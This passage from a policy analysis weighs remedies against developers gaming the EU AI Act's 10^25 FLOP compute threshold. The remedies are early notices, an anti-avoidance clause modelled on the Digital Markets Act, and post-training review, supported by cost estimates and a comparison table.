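A new notice line gives developers only a weak reason to stay below it. If the notice costs €10,000 to prepare, the same cost formula implies that a developer would shorten its run to avoid the notice only if it had planned to exceed the line by no more than about 3%. The number of notices should be manageable, because Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organizations with models above even 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024. Legal certainty would fall very little, because the trigger is a number and a provider caught by mistake would only have filled in a form.

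Providers may still object that the forms reveal their plans and that reporting duties tend to grow. American industry groups have already argued that the Commerce Department underestimated the paperwork for its proposed reporting rule. But the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the EU to be able to check compute claims, which is difficult for models it doesn't know about. Even Ball would keep reporting requirements, though only for the largest runs.

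A loose counterpart in banking is the Basel rule that banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish their 13 indicators, even if they are far from G-SIB status. Raising that limit to €350 billion would cut the additional reporting group by 60%, according to *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026). Regulators therefore also face pressure to reduce early reporting, and a short AI notice is more likely to last.

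### Disregarding arrangements made to avoid duties

Legislators can't foresee every way of dividing or relabeling a training effort, so an anti-avoidance clause lets the regulator ignore an arrangement whose purpose is to keep a company below a threshold.

The EU already has an anti-circumvention rule in its Digital Markets Act, which places competition duties on the largest online platforms, or "gatekeepers". The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper based partly on whether it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 forbids companies from splitting up their services, by contract or technical means, to get around these thresholds, and the Commission can still designate a company that does. The AI Act has no equivalent clause for training compute.

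Such a clause would let the Commission add up the compute of the two models behind one chatbot if the developer had separated them to stay below 10^25. That case may be rare, because by the formula used earlier, halving the compute behind each answer could reduce the value of a €36 million effort by about €26 million, far more than any published estimate of compliance costs. Even if specialization recovers most of that value, a developer would rarely split a model for legal reasons alone.

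The clause would be more useful against relabeling, which costs almost nothing. A provider might publish its synthetic data only to lower its compute total, or describe a discarded batch of data as a failed experiment. The clause could also apply to modifiers who coordinate so that each stays just below a third of the original model's compute. It does nothing about false reports, which are already illegal. It shouldn't apply to a developer that simply trains a smaller model, because there is no arrangement to disregard.

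Its main drawback is that it makes the law less certain. Motives are hard to prove, and most arrangements also have an ordinary explanation. A developer may keep a programming model separate because it is cheaper to update, and may still have asked its lawyers how this affects the total. If legal advice alone counted against the developer, companies would stop writing it down, and honest ones might avoid sensible designs.

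A narrow anti-avoidance rule would require the Commission to show that the combined compute exceeds the threshold and that avoiding duties was a main purpose of the arrangement. The provider could respond with evidence of a technical or commercial reason for the arrangement. It could also ask the AI Office for an opinion before training. These advance opinions would take up scarce staff time, but less than a mistaken designation would.

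Pistillo and Villalobos prefer specific rules, such as their 15% limit for fine-tuning and lower thresholds for enlarged or distilled models. With specific rules, developers know in advance what counts, but there isn't yet enough evidence to set the number each rule needs. A general clause needs no such number, but lawyers would have to argue later about what counts. It makes most sense as a supplement for cases the specific rules don't cover.

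### Reviewing models that reported just under the line

The last remedy is to check the reported compute again after training. The Commission could ask every provider that reported between 0.7 and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for its final token count, chip-hours and training logs, and could take a random sample of those that reported less. It could also allow a smaller margin than 30%, since the run is over.

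Such a review addresses underreporting and convenient choices about what to leave out. Its effect depends on how often it catches them. Suppose the Office reviews half of the models and detects half of the false reports among them. A provider hiding a model then has a 25% chance of being caught. With a fine of €15 million, the expected penalty is €3.75 million, which is more than a compliance cost of €1 million but less than one of €10 million. Reviewing every model near the line would raise the expected penalty to €7.5 million. Backdated duties and damage to the provider's reputation would add to the expected penalty.

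An honest provider would have to keep its records and spend staff time answering questions, but it would not come under the systemic-risk duties by mistake if the review confirmed its figures. The review would therefore damage legal certainty less than an anti-avoidance clause would, as long as it had a time limit so that developers weren't left wondering for ten years whether an old model was over the threshold.

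The review depends on the early notice, because without it the Office can't know which models fall just below the threshold. The next table applies the remedies to four cases.

| Case | Notice from half | Anti-avoidance clause | Later review | Designation below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run cut from 1.1 to 0.99 × 10^25 | Reported | Doesn't apply | Confirms the total | Only if capable or influential enough |
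| Two models of 0.6 × 10^25 in one chatbot | Both reported | Applies if avoidance was a main purpose | Checks that they are separate | Possible for either one |
| A true 1.04 × 10^25 reported as 0.8 | Reported | Doesn't apply | Should catch it | Not needed once the true total is known |
| A distilled student at 0.35 × 10^25 | Not reported | Rarely applies | Only by random sampling | Possible, if the Commission finds it |

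### How much leakage is acceptable?

If compute is only a first filter, as Transformer's article argues, regulators could ignore most gaming of the threshold. When legislators chose 10^25 FLOP, they accepted leaving out models that happen to use 0.95 × 10^25, so leaving out a model that its developer deliberately kept at 0.99 × 10^25 adds little to the risk they already accepted.

This argument is persuasive for models slightly below the line. It doesn't apply to a developer that trains with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and reports 0.9 × 10^25, because that model is well above the line. It is also weaker for distilled and heavily fine-tuned models, which can be far more capable than their compute totals suggest. A regulator can therefore ignore models that are accurately reported as just below the line, and focus its staff on false reports and on unusually capable models with low totals.

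The EU threshold does more than select models for a closer look, however, because crossing it brings the full set of duties unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal. It would work more like the filter its defenders describe if crossing it brought only a notice and some tests, and the expensive duties depended on the test results. Developers would then have less reason to avoid the threshold, and regulators would lose less when one did.

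Lowering the threshold to eliminate leakage would be expensive. Suppose 30 models lie between 0.5 and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and developers deliberately kept three of them below the threshold. Halving the threshold would put all 30 under the full duties, at a total cost of €30 million if compliance costs €1 million per model, and other developers would start keeping their models just below the new threshold. Requiring a notice for each of the 30, at €10,000 per notice, would cost €300,000 and help the Commission decide which models to examine.
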